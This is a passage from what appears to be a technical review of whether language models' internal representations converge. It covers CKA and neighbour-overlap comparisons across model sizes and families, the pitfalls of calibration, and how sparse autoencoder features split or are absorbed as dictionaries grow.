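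This also changes what the Aristotelian hypothesis means. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the collection, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse structure too. They suggest that the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that disappears are two views of the same thing. In the small set, Gröger and colleagues found that agreement grew most clearly with capability at *k* = 10 and less steeply at *k* = 100. Together with the weak trend among a million pairs, this suggests that the growth is concentrated at an intermediate level of detail, roughly the nearest 1% of inputs, and weakens at finer and coarser levels. The two studies used different models, so this reading is tentative.

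Shi and colleagues object that the collapse is at least partly an effect of holding *k* fixed, since the *k* nearest neighbors in a larger collection are closer to each item and the measure therefore tests agreement over shorter distances. In their test on captioned photographs, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384. When they kept the ratio of *k* to set size constant, the medians for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 were within 4% of each other.

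However, Shi and colleagues' own control comparisons support Koepke and colleagues on the main point. If a finer scale always lowered overlap this much, it should do so for any two models. Shi and colleagues fitted the rate of decline for three kinds of pairs, and the table expresses each rate as the share of the overlap that remains after the set grows 64-fold.

| Pair of models | Slope of log overlap on log set size | Overlap kept after 64-fold growth |
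|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | −0.57 | about 9% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | about 42% |
| Two Pythia-410M models with different random seeds | −0.01 | about 96% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −1.00 | 1.6% |

The two Pythia models agree about as well at fine scales as at coarse ones, which shows that neighbour overlap can stay high on a larger test set when the representations are alike. Most of the overlap between the vision and language models disappears as the test set grows. The middle row is harder to reconcile with Koepke and colleagues, who report that overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. The choice of models may explain the difference. For comparisons between language models, an overlap score means little without the size of the test set, and scores from sets of different sizes are comparable only at a similar ratio of *k* to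 *n*.

### What calibrating a maximum does

The case against global convergence depends on the loss of the CKA trend after calibration, but Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration procedure itself may have removed the trend. The procedure compares the highest real score with the highest chance score, and the two need not come from the same layers. Two models may match best at layers with few effective dimensions, where chance contributes little, while the shuffled data score highest at layers with many. The best match is then compared with the chance level of different layers. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score, the trend disappears or reverses even though the representations have not become less similar.

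They compared four families of language models with the 17 vision models used by Gröger and colleagues. In all four families, the calibration threshold followed the highest chance level among the layers. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Sizes (parameters) | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
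| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia's trend remains after the correction because raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while the chance threshold rose by only 0.0063. In the other families, the threshold rose at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, instead of searching across layers, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the raw one in all four families. On this evidence, global similarity between vision and language models may well grow with size, and the corrected test does not rule it out.

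The explanation is incomplete, though. For LLaMA-1, Shi and colleagues also calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. They had predicted that the trend would persist, but it reversed to −0.88. The comparison includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a trend within either family to reach significance.

Two studies also disagree about how much calibration changes the results for debiased CKA. This measure already averages zero for unrelated models, so calibration should have little to remove. Shi and colleagues found this to be the case, with trends moving by no more than 0.06 in any family, but Gröger and colleagues report that the trend dropped from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues measured trends within families, while Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all models together, but it isn't obvious why that would make the effect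 of calibration so different.

Neighbour overlap avoids most of these difficulties because its chance level is the same at every layer, but it still depends on other choices, such as how activations are processed before models are compared. Huh and colleagues clip unusually large activations, and with clipping the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors to unit length without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

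## Language models compared with each other across sizes

Researchers have to compare language models directly to find out whether larger ones are also more like each other, because agreement with vision models doesn't show this.

### The 2023 comparison inside Pythia

In an early study, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the 6.9B Pythia model with the 1.0B, 1.4B and 2.8B models, using the versions trained on deduplicated text. They gave both models in a pair the same sequence of 1,024 tokens and counted each token position as one input. They then computed CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and averaged the results over 1,000 sequences.

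The early layers of all three smaller models resembled the early layers of the 6.9B model. Brown and colleagues suggest that the first layers of any language model have to reassemble words and phrases that the tokenizer split, which would give them a common task. The layers of the 6.9B model fell into three blocks: the first three layers, the last layer and everything in between. CKA was high between layers of the same block and low between layers of different blocks. The same pattern appeared between models, and the middle layers of the 1.0B and 1.4B models resembled those of the 6.9B model.

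The 2.8B model did not follow the trend. Its middle layers had low CKA with those of the 1.0B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, and its early block contained two layers instead of three. Its performance would not have predicted this, since Pythia models improve steadily with size. Brown and colleagues suggest its attention heads as a cause, because they have 80 dimensions, compared with 128 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models. But the 1.0B model's heads have 256 dimensions and that model matches the others well, so head size is a weak explanation on its own. The comparison includes one training run per size, so the difference could also be an accident of training. The second 2.8B model, which EleutherAI trained on the original Pile, could help distinguish the two explanations.

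The rise of chance-level CKA with width cannot explain these findings, because Brown and colleagues used debiased CKA. Even ordinary CKA would have had the opposite effect, raising the 2.8B model's score relative to those of the two smaller models. For 1,024 inputs, the formula for isotropic noise gives a chance level against the 6.9B model of 0.73 for the two smaller models and 0.76 for the 2.8B model, which is wider.

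Even after debiasing, two models can look similar because they read the same tokens. A common token such as "the" occurs many times in a sequence, and a model's input layer gives every occurrence the same vector, even if the model is untrained and its word vectors are random. Two untrained models would therefore have repeated vectors at the same positions. If one pair of positions in a hundred holds the same token, debiased CKA between the input vectors of two untrained models with widths of 2,048 and 4,096 would be well above 0.9. Some of this similarity survives in the early layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The study has no untrained baseline to show how much of the early-layer similarity comes from learning.

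This effect can only raise similarity, so it cannot explain the low scores of the 2.8B model. CKA gives the most weight to inputs with large activation vectors, so a few extreme activations in one model could lower its score against all the others.

### Why later studies compare different families

Shared training data could also explain the similarity between Pythia models, and comparisons across many model families suggest that shared data matters. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 104 language models with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dog barks" and "the dog bark". They subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and treated the difference as the model's representation of that detail. They measured neighbour overlap on these differences, with *k*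 set to 1% of the test set.

Average overlap was 0.47 in English, 0.41 in Chinese and 0.14 in Russian, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the models so that similar ones lay close together, models from the same family clustered together regardless of size. On the Chinese sentences, models trained mainly on English formed one cluster, and bilingual and multilingual models formed another. Training data therefore affects which models are alike, so a study of size has to control for it.

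*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how six instruction-tuned models represent emotions. The most similar pair, with an RSA score of 0.919, was Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are from the same family.

### Comparing models by the directions that promote words

Murphy and Brostow ran the most detailed test of how size affects similarity between models from different families. They compared 23 base models (models without instruction tuning) with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from five families: Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3. Excluding pairs from the same family leaves 207 comparisons.

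Instead of comparing activations directly, they compared the word-promoting directions from their steering experiment. They find these directions with the Jacobian lens, which works backwards from the output. There, each word *t* has a vector *u*ₜ, essentially its row of the unembedding, and the word's score rises with the dot product of *u*ₜ and the final residual stream. A small push δ at an earlier layer ℓ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream. For small pushes, the shift is approximately *J*ℓ δ, where *J*ℓ is a matrix of derivatives averaged over many texts and positions. The word's score therefore changes in proportion to

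$$u_t^{\top}J_\ell\,\delta=v_t^{\top}\delta,\qquad v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

and a push of fixed size raises the score most if it points along *v*ₜ.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the output vector for *cat* is (1, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the final score for *cat*. If the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first, the lens vector for *cat* at the earlier layer is (1, 2). At that layer, a push of length 1 raises the score by 1 along the first axis, by 2 along the second, and by about 2.24 along (1, 2). The lens vector thus combines the output vector with what the later layers do to the residual stream.

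Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 common English words, each a single token in all five families. For each model, they subtracted the mean of the vectors and made a table of the cosine similarities between them. They then compared the models' tables with CKA. Two models score highly if words whose vectors point in similar directions in one model also have vectors that point in similar directions in the other.

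The comparison assumes that the angles between a model's directions are not arbitrary. They would be arbitrary if later layers could undo any stretch of the residual stream, as in the four-word example with its stretched meaning axis. Murphy and Brostow prove that normalization, a standard step in transformers, prevents this. It scales each vector to a fixed length before a layer reads the residual stream. Suppose a stretch triples the first axis. After scaling to length 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unchanged, but (1, 1) becomes (0.95, 0.32) instead of (0.71, 0.71). A linear map that leaves the first two vectors unchanged also leaves the third unchanged, so no linear map can undo the stretch. Only rotations, reflections and overall rescaling can be undone, and those preserve angles. The proof applies to the angles within each model and does not imply that two models have similar angles.

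Murphy and Brostow chose debiased CKA because the models differ greatly in width. With 1,456 words, the isotropic formula gives ordinary CKA a chance level of 0.35 for two models of width 768 (Pythia-160M) and 0.78 for two of width 5,120 (Pythia-12B). They also compared layers at the same relative depth, which avoids the bias from searching for the best-matching pair.

Matching layers by depth is reasonable, because layers at similar depths tend to group inputs in similar ways. In one example from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), six of a text's ten nearest neighbours were the same in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and a late layer of Gemma-2-9B, while none were the same in layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model.

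### How much of the agreement comes from the layers

Average CKA between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78, levelling off between 60% and 87% of the way through the models. Shuffling the words gave a CKA of 0.002, so chance explains almost none of this similarity. But the lens vectors start from each model's output vectors, which may already be similar across models before any other layer contributes. The table shows the late-layer score beside the controls.

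| Comparison between families | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors, late layers | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Lens vectors with trained output vectors but random layers (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Late-layer lens vectors, after removing what the output vectors predict | 0.54 |
| Late-layer lens vectors, after removing word co-occurrence statistics | 0.72 |
| Activations, late layers | 0.76 |
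| Activations, late layers, with unusually large values clipped | 0.88 |

The output vectors alone reach 0.64, so most of the agreement is already present in how models represent words at the output. That agreement also results from training, but it is not evidence that the layers in between do similar things. As a control, Murphy and Brostow kept the trained output vectors and reset the other layers to random weights. The score was 0.57, so the trained layers add about 0.21. The part of the lens vectors' geometry that the output vectors do not predict also agrees between model families, at 0.54.

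Another possibility is that the models agree only because their training texts contain similar word statistics. To test this, the researchers used word co-occurrence counts and GloVe, an older set of word vectors computed from such counts, to predict each model's table of similarities. After they removed the predicted part, CKA was still 0.72. Simple co-occurrence statistics therefore explain little of the agreement. More complex patterns in the text could still explain it, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict.

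Clipping unusually large activation values raised CKA from 0.76 to 0.88, so a small number of extreme values can hide a good deal of similarity. Murphy and Brostow found coordinates with unusually high variance in the late-layer activations of 7 of the 17 models they checked. Pythia-2.8B was also one of their models, but the only notable exception they report in the lens comparison is Gemma-3. Whatever made Pythia-2.8B stand out in the 2023 study does not seem to change how the model's directions for words relate to each other. Extreme activations would be consistent with both results, although neither study tests that explanation.

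A second version of the lens comparison treats two words as similar if activations on real text tend to point towards both of them or away from both. This similarity measure does not depend on the choice of coordinates. With it, CKA was 0.91 in late layers, compared with 0.54 when the lens vectors came from random layers.

Models with high CKA can still respond differently when pushed towards the same word. Murphy and Brostow pushed 17 models towards each of 300 words, using the model's own lens vector for the word, and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,200 other words changed. The correlation between these changes in models from different families was only about 0.45. It rose to between 0.62 and 0.68 when they pushed along the average activation for each word instead.

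### Growth with size and the plateau near one billion parameters

To measure the effect of size, Murphy and Brostow fitted a regression to the late-layer scores of all 207 pairs:

$$A_{ij}=a_{F(i)F(j)}+\gamma\cdot\frac{\log_{10}N_i+\log_{10}N_j}{2}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the CKA between models *i* and *j*, and *N* is a model's number of parameters. Each pair of families has its own baseline *a*, so differences between family pairs, such as Llama–Pythia and Qwen–Gemma, do not affect the estimated effect of size. The slope γ is the gain in similarity when both models become ten times larger, and the expected gain is half that if only one does.

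The estimated slope was 0.052, with a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.087. The interval comes from resampling models instead of pairs, because the 207 pairs reuse the same 23 models and are not independent. If growth were steady, going from two 1-billion-parameter models to two 10-billion-parameter models would raise CKA by about 0.05. However, most of the growth occurred below about 1 billion parameters, and the scores levelled off above that.

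Measurement noise in the lens does not explain the plateau. Lens vectors computed from separate halves of the text agreed at 0.98 or better, so larger models had room to score above 0.78. The plateau may be partly due to the test words, which are all common English words. Models with 1 billion parameters may already have learned the main relations between such words. Larger models could still become more alike in how they represent rare words or long passages.

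The evidence that similarity grows with model size below the plateau is also weak. Only three of the 23 models, two Pythia models and the smallest Qwen3 model, have fewer than 1 billion parameters. They appear in 48 of the 207 pairs, but three models are too few to tell whether small models in general are less alike or these three are unusual.

Neighbour overlap gives a somewhat different result. With *k* = 10 and a correction for chance, overlap between the lens vectors rose by 0.068 (interval 0.042 to 0.101) for each tenfold increase in the size of both models. Murphy and Brostow also fitted a separate slope for each family, using each model's average overlap with the other families. All five slopes were positive, from 0.010 to 0.050 per tenfold increase in the size of that model alone. The OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families have no models below 1 billion parameters, so their positive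 slopes must come from increases in overlap above that size. Each of these families has only three or four models, and the smallest slope is close to zero. Still, the slopes suggest that the plateau is specific to CKA and that agreement on the nearest neighbours continues to grow slowly with model size.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern between vision and language models. After null calibration, neighbour overlap kept its trend with capability, but CKA lost most of its trend. The overlap here depends little on the choice of test set, unlike overlap between vision and language models. Using between 250 and 1,250 of the words, or setting *k* anywhere from 5 to 50, changed the overlap by at most 0.011.

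For ordinary activations, Murphy and Brostow used only neighbour overlap to measure the size trend. Overlap between clipped activations in late layers also grew with size, but the interval for the slope runs from 0.006 to 0.113. The overlap therefore probably grows with size, but the growth could be negligible or larger than it is for the lens vectors.

Gemma-3 is an exception because its late-layer CKA with other families is between 0.66 and 0.71, lower than that of every other family at all sizes. The text-only 1B model scores low too, so image processing, which only the versions with 4 billion or more parameters have, does not seem to fully explain the low scores. Of the models checked for coordinates with unusually high variance, only Gemma-3 models had them in their lens vectors. These coordinates may lower Gemma-3's scores, but only two models had them in late layers.

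*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* uses a different kind of test and offers limited support for a plateau. Adding models of 7 billion parameters or more to a set of smaller instruction-tuned models did not shift the distribution of RSA scores. The study covered only six models and only emotional content, so it could easily miss a gain of a few hundredths.

### Nearby and distant sentences

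Two models can have a high overall similarity score yet differ in how they represent inputs that lie close together. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a version of RSA that can focus on such inputs. They applied it to 16 models, including BERT and similar models that fill in missing words, two GPT-2 models, and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to about 7 billion parameters. For each sentence, they averaged a model's second-to-last-layer activations over all tokens.

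Their method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, ranks the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and computes a weighted correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\mathrm{NW\text{-}RSA}=\frac{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^{2}\;\sum W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^{2}}}$$

Here *ũ*ᵢⱼ and *ṽ*ᵢⱼ are the ranks of the distance between sentences *i* and *j* in the two models, minus their weighted averages. In the simplest version, the weight *W*ᵢⱼ is 1 if either sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When *k* is large enough to include every pair, the result is ordinary RSA.

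On 10,000 sentences from the web, the average score was about 0.10 with the 50 nearest neighbours, 0.31 with the 2,000 nearest and 0.53 for all pairs. Wu and Khosla conclude that the models share a broad layout but match much less closely in how they arrange nearby sentences. They constructed an example to show that the method does not force this result. In it, two models with identical neighbourhoods arranged differently overall have a local score of 1.00 and a global score of 0.14.

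The way Wu and Khosla select pairs of sentences can lower the local score when two models agree imperfectly. They count a pair if it is close in *either* model, which includes many pairs that are close in one and far apart in the other, and these lower the correlation. Suppose the distances in two models follow a joint normal distribution with an overall rank correlation of 0.53, so that the models agree equally well at every distance. If we keep only the pairs that are among the closest 0.5% in either model, the rank correlation falls to about −0.25. This is not an exact baseline for Wu and Khosla's score of 0.10, because they select neighbours separately for each sentence. But the example shows that a low local score does not by itself mean that models agree less about nearby sentences.

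Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it does not select pairs by distance. They had a language model write 150 groups of 50 sentences, with every sentence in a group expressing the same meaning. Agreement within these groups averaged 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 between sentences from different groups. It was lower, at 0.33, in groups that shared a grammatical structure but differed in meaning. Wu and Khosla point out that sentences with the same meaning need not be close neighbours in a model, so the two results do not contradict each other. If such sentences do tend to be close, however, the result suggests that part of the drop to 0.10 comes from selecting pairs by distance.

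Local agreement can also be low on average and still rise with model size. For example, suppose pairs of small models score 0.05 locally and 0.52 overall, while pairs of large models score 0.15 and 0.54. The averages are 0.10 and 0.53, as in the study, but local agreement rises five times as much as overall agreement. Wu and Khosla also distinguish the level of agreement from its trend when they compare their results with those of Gröger and colleagues, who measured how agreement changes with capability.

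The study does not test whether agreement grows with size. Its scores are averages over pairs of models that differ in size, family, age and training objective. The largest models are among the newest, and all of them were trained to predict the next token, whereas eight of the smaller ones were trained to fill in missing words or detect altered ones. Even a clear difference between the small and large models therefore could not be attributed to size.

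### Which changes to a sentence reduce agreement

Wu and Khosla also asked which properties of sentences produce the agreement. In counterfactual RSA, model A reads the original sentences, and its table of distances stays the same throughout. Model B reads both the originals and altered versions. Each entry in its table is the distance between one original sentence and the altered version of another:

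$$D^{B,g}_{ij}=d\big(f_B(x_i),\,f_B(g(x_j))\big)$$

where *g* is the alteration and *f*_B(*x*) is model B's representation of sentence *x*. If the alteration changes something that contributes to the agreement, the correlation between the two tables should fall.

Agreement fell most, from 0.43 to 0.18, when the researchers changed the logical scope of a sentence, for example by replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". It hardly changed when they swapped who did what to whom, altered the grammatical hierarchy or reversed the order of two sentences.

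One explanation is that models share a strong distinction between negative and affirmative sentences but represent the other properties less consistently. However, the alterations also differ in whether they replace words. Changing "the president advised the doctor" to "the doctor advised the president" keeps every word, while the change in logical scope replaces "nobody" with "a person". This difference might partly explain the larger drop. Wu and Khosla argue that it is not the whole explanation, because the drop grows through the middle layers, where a difference in words alone should matter less. They acknowledge that an alteration can change several properties at once, so the experiment does not identify the cause.

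The small drops are hard to interpret as well, because a model may represent who advised whom along a direction with little variance. Reversing the roles would then barely change the distances between sentences about different topics, even if both models encode and use the roles.

Agreement between models falls further when word order is changed more severely. On a separate set of generated sentences, agreement was 0.47 when both models read the originals, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the same words in random order. In the first layer, agreement was nearly as high for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, and the difference grew through the middle layers. Similarity between early layers thus mostly reflects which words are present, which is consistent with the concern about early-layer similarity in the 2023 Pythia study.

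Models' representations are also somewhat similar for text without meaning. When the two models were given lists of invented words, RSA was 0.31. It was 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented words and 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words. Some of the similarity between language models must therefore come from properties such as spelling, length or how the tokenizer divides a string.

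## Dictionaries of growing size on one fixed model

A larger model might encode more features than a smaller one, or divide the same features more finely. Comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on each model could show which, but latents also change with the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, even when the model stays the same. Narrower latents in a larger model are therefore weak evidence that it divides features more finely until we know how much dictionary size alone can narrow them.

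### Latents that split and latents that appear

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from two earlier results at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a latent that fired on base64, an encoding that writes binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. Replacing one latent with several more specific ones in this way is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

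The model is the same in both cases. The larger dictionary divides base64 text, which the smaller one already covered, among several latents, and it adds latents for chemical elements that the smaller one had left out.

### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Splitting can lower the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder's training loss. Suppose a model represents a base64 digit as *b* + *d*, where *b* and *d* are orthogonal unit vectors. All base64 text shares *b*, and *d* is specific to digits. A dictionary with one base64 latent reconstructs *b* but misses *d*, which leaves a squared error of 1. A larger dictionary can remove this error by keeping the latent for *b* and adding one for *d*, but then two latents fire on every digit. If it instead gives a single latent the combined direction *b* + *d*, only one fires. If letters and encoded text also get combined latents, the general latent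 has no inputs left to fire on and can disappear.

Both solutions reconstruct the input exactly, so the one with the lower sparsity penalty has the lower loss. If the penalty is λ per active latent, the combined latent lowers it by λ per input. The reduction is smaller if the penalty is proportional to activation strength. Dictionary directions usually have length 1, but *b* + *d* has length √2, so the combined latent needs an activation of about 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ instead of 2λ.

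The same incentive applies to unrelated features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary then has no latent for "blue", although the network still represents colour separately from shape.

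### The letter S and the word "short"

Splitting can also be incomplete, so that the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In their main example, one latent fires on words that start with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

Let *s* be the model's direction for "starts with S" and *w* its direction for the word "short", where both again have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If we ignore all other features, the model represents "short" as *s* + *w* and any other S word as *s*. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both representations perfectly.

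| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | *s* | *s* |
| Direction of the "short" latent | *w* | *s* + *w* |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Active latents on another S word | 1 | 1 |

With absorption, the general latent's encoder computes the dot product of the input with *s* − *w*. For another S word the result is 1, so the latent fires. For "short" the result is (*s* − *w*)·(*s* + *w*) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not fire. The "short" latent then supplies both directions.

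Suppose 250 of 1,000 inputs start with S and 50 of those are "short", the frequencies used in a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues. Without absorption, 200 inputs activate one latent and 50 activate two, for a total of 300 activations. With absorption, each of the 250 inputs activates one latent, for a total of 250. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so with a penalty of λ per activation, the loss falls from 300λ to 250λ. If the penalty is on activation strength instead, and the directions have length 1, the loss falls to about 271λ. Partial absorption also lowers the loss under this second penalty, so gradient descent can reach full absorption in small steps.

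In the toy experiment, a dictionary with four latents recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with a more general one, the dictionary learned the version with absorption. Some absorption remained even when the narrower feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. On inputs with both features, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.

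Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the general one, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

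They then tested whether the model uses that contribution. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and measured how much its preference for S depended on each latent. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Removing that latent had almost no effect once they had taken the probe's direction out of it. The model was therefore still using "starts with S" to spell "short", so the gap was in the dictionary.

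Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more frequent in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per input. The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

### Sorting latents into new and old

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in a smaller one. They counted the latent as new if this value was below 0.7, and otherwise as a re-description of information that the smaller dictionary already had.

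They chose the threshold by adding latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the smaller dictionary already supplied that direction, so the sum contained it twice. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4, so it has to be found again for each model.

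By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were new. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 13% higher. The other 879 latents outnumber those in the smaller dictionary, so at least 111 of them must share a counterpart with another latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of new latents after doubling a dictionary as one-third, so the share may be lower for other pairs of sizes.

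In the stitching experiment, Leask and colleagues turned the smaller dictionary into the larger one step by step. They first added the new latents. Then they linked every remaining pair of latents whose similarity was above the threshold, and in each linked group they replaced the smaller dictionary's latents with the larger one's. Adding the new latents reduced the error by almost 10%. Replacing a group almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected from the sparsity argument, but often increased the error.

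Together, though, the replacements must have reduced the error. The procedure ends with the larger dictionary, whose error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, and the new latents account for only about half of that reduction. The re-describing latents therefore also add detail. This makes sense for a case like base64, where separate latents for digits and letters capture a distinction that the general latent missed.

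Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues tested this with a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. The second autoencoder's latents resembled those in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents.

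A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein, just as the absorbing latent in the earlier example contains *w* as well as *s*. The decomposition therefore shows that the latent contains more general features, but not that the model lacks a feature for Einstein.

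### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues propose a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder has one dictionary, but its early latents must also reconstruct the input without help from the later ones. Apart from an auxiliary term against dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\rVert_2^{2}$$

where the second vector is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five values of *m* from 2,048 to 65,536, and limited the average number of active latents instead of adding a penalty.

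The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first level contains only the general latent for S. If that latent fires on "short", the first level misses *w* and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the first level misses both *s* and *w* and has an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the word exactly either way. Absorption thus adds 1 to the loss for every "short" and subtracts only λ. In any useful dictionary λ is below 1, because otherwise leaving out a feature of strength 1 would not increase the loss. The remedy does nothing when both latents are on the same level, because absorption then adds no error.

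With an average of 40 active latents per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of the same type. It needed one latent per letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into the model, its predictions were about equally good with either dictionary, at least when more latents were allowed to be active.

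These results suggest that general latents disappear because of the training loss, not because the model lacks general features. However, nesting doesn't make the dictionary unique, since the researchers choose the levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same features in another training run or at another sparsity level.

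### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feed-forward network in Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

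Only 42% of the latents were shared. This is far more than chance would produce, because a random direction's best match among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents that several dictionaries shared were easier to interpret on average, but many of the unshared ones also had clear meanings, so a single dictionary misses some interpretable properties of the activations.

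In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. The model also differs, so comparing these two numbers doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose tested that effect separately on Pythia-160M, where the shared fraction fell as they added latents. It also fell when they allowed more active latents per input, and rose with longer training.

Leask and colleagues found much better agreement. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. They used an easier test, which compares only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same one. Allowing shared matches probably isn't the main reason for the better agreement, because Paulo and Belrose report that it changes their results little. The type of dictionary is a more likely cause. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries used a penalty on activation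 strength, while Paulo and Belrose's main experiments kept a fixed number of latents active. When Paulo and Belrose compared the two types on GPT-2, the dictionaries with the penalty agreed more.

### Scaling laws and continuous features

Reconstruction error falls predictably as dictionaries grow. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues give an idea of the rate.

| Latents | Mean squared error | Reduction from the previous size |
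|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 6% |

As the dictionaries grow, each doubling reduces the error by a smaller percentage, whereas under a pure power law the percentage would stay the same. This may be because some of the error would remain with any dictionary of this kind, or because the largest dictionary needed more than the 300 million tokens that all eight were trained on.

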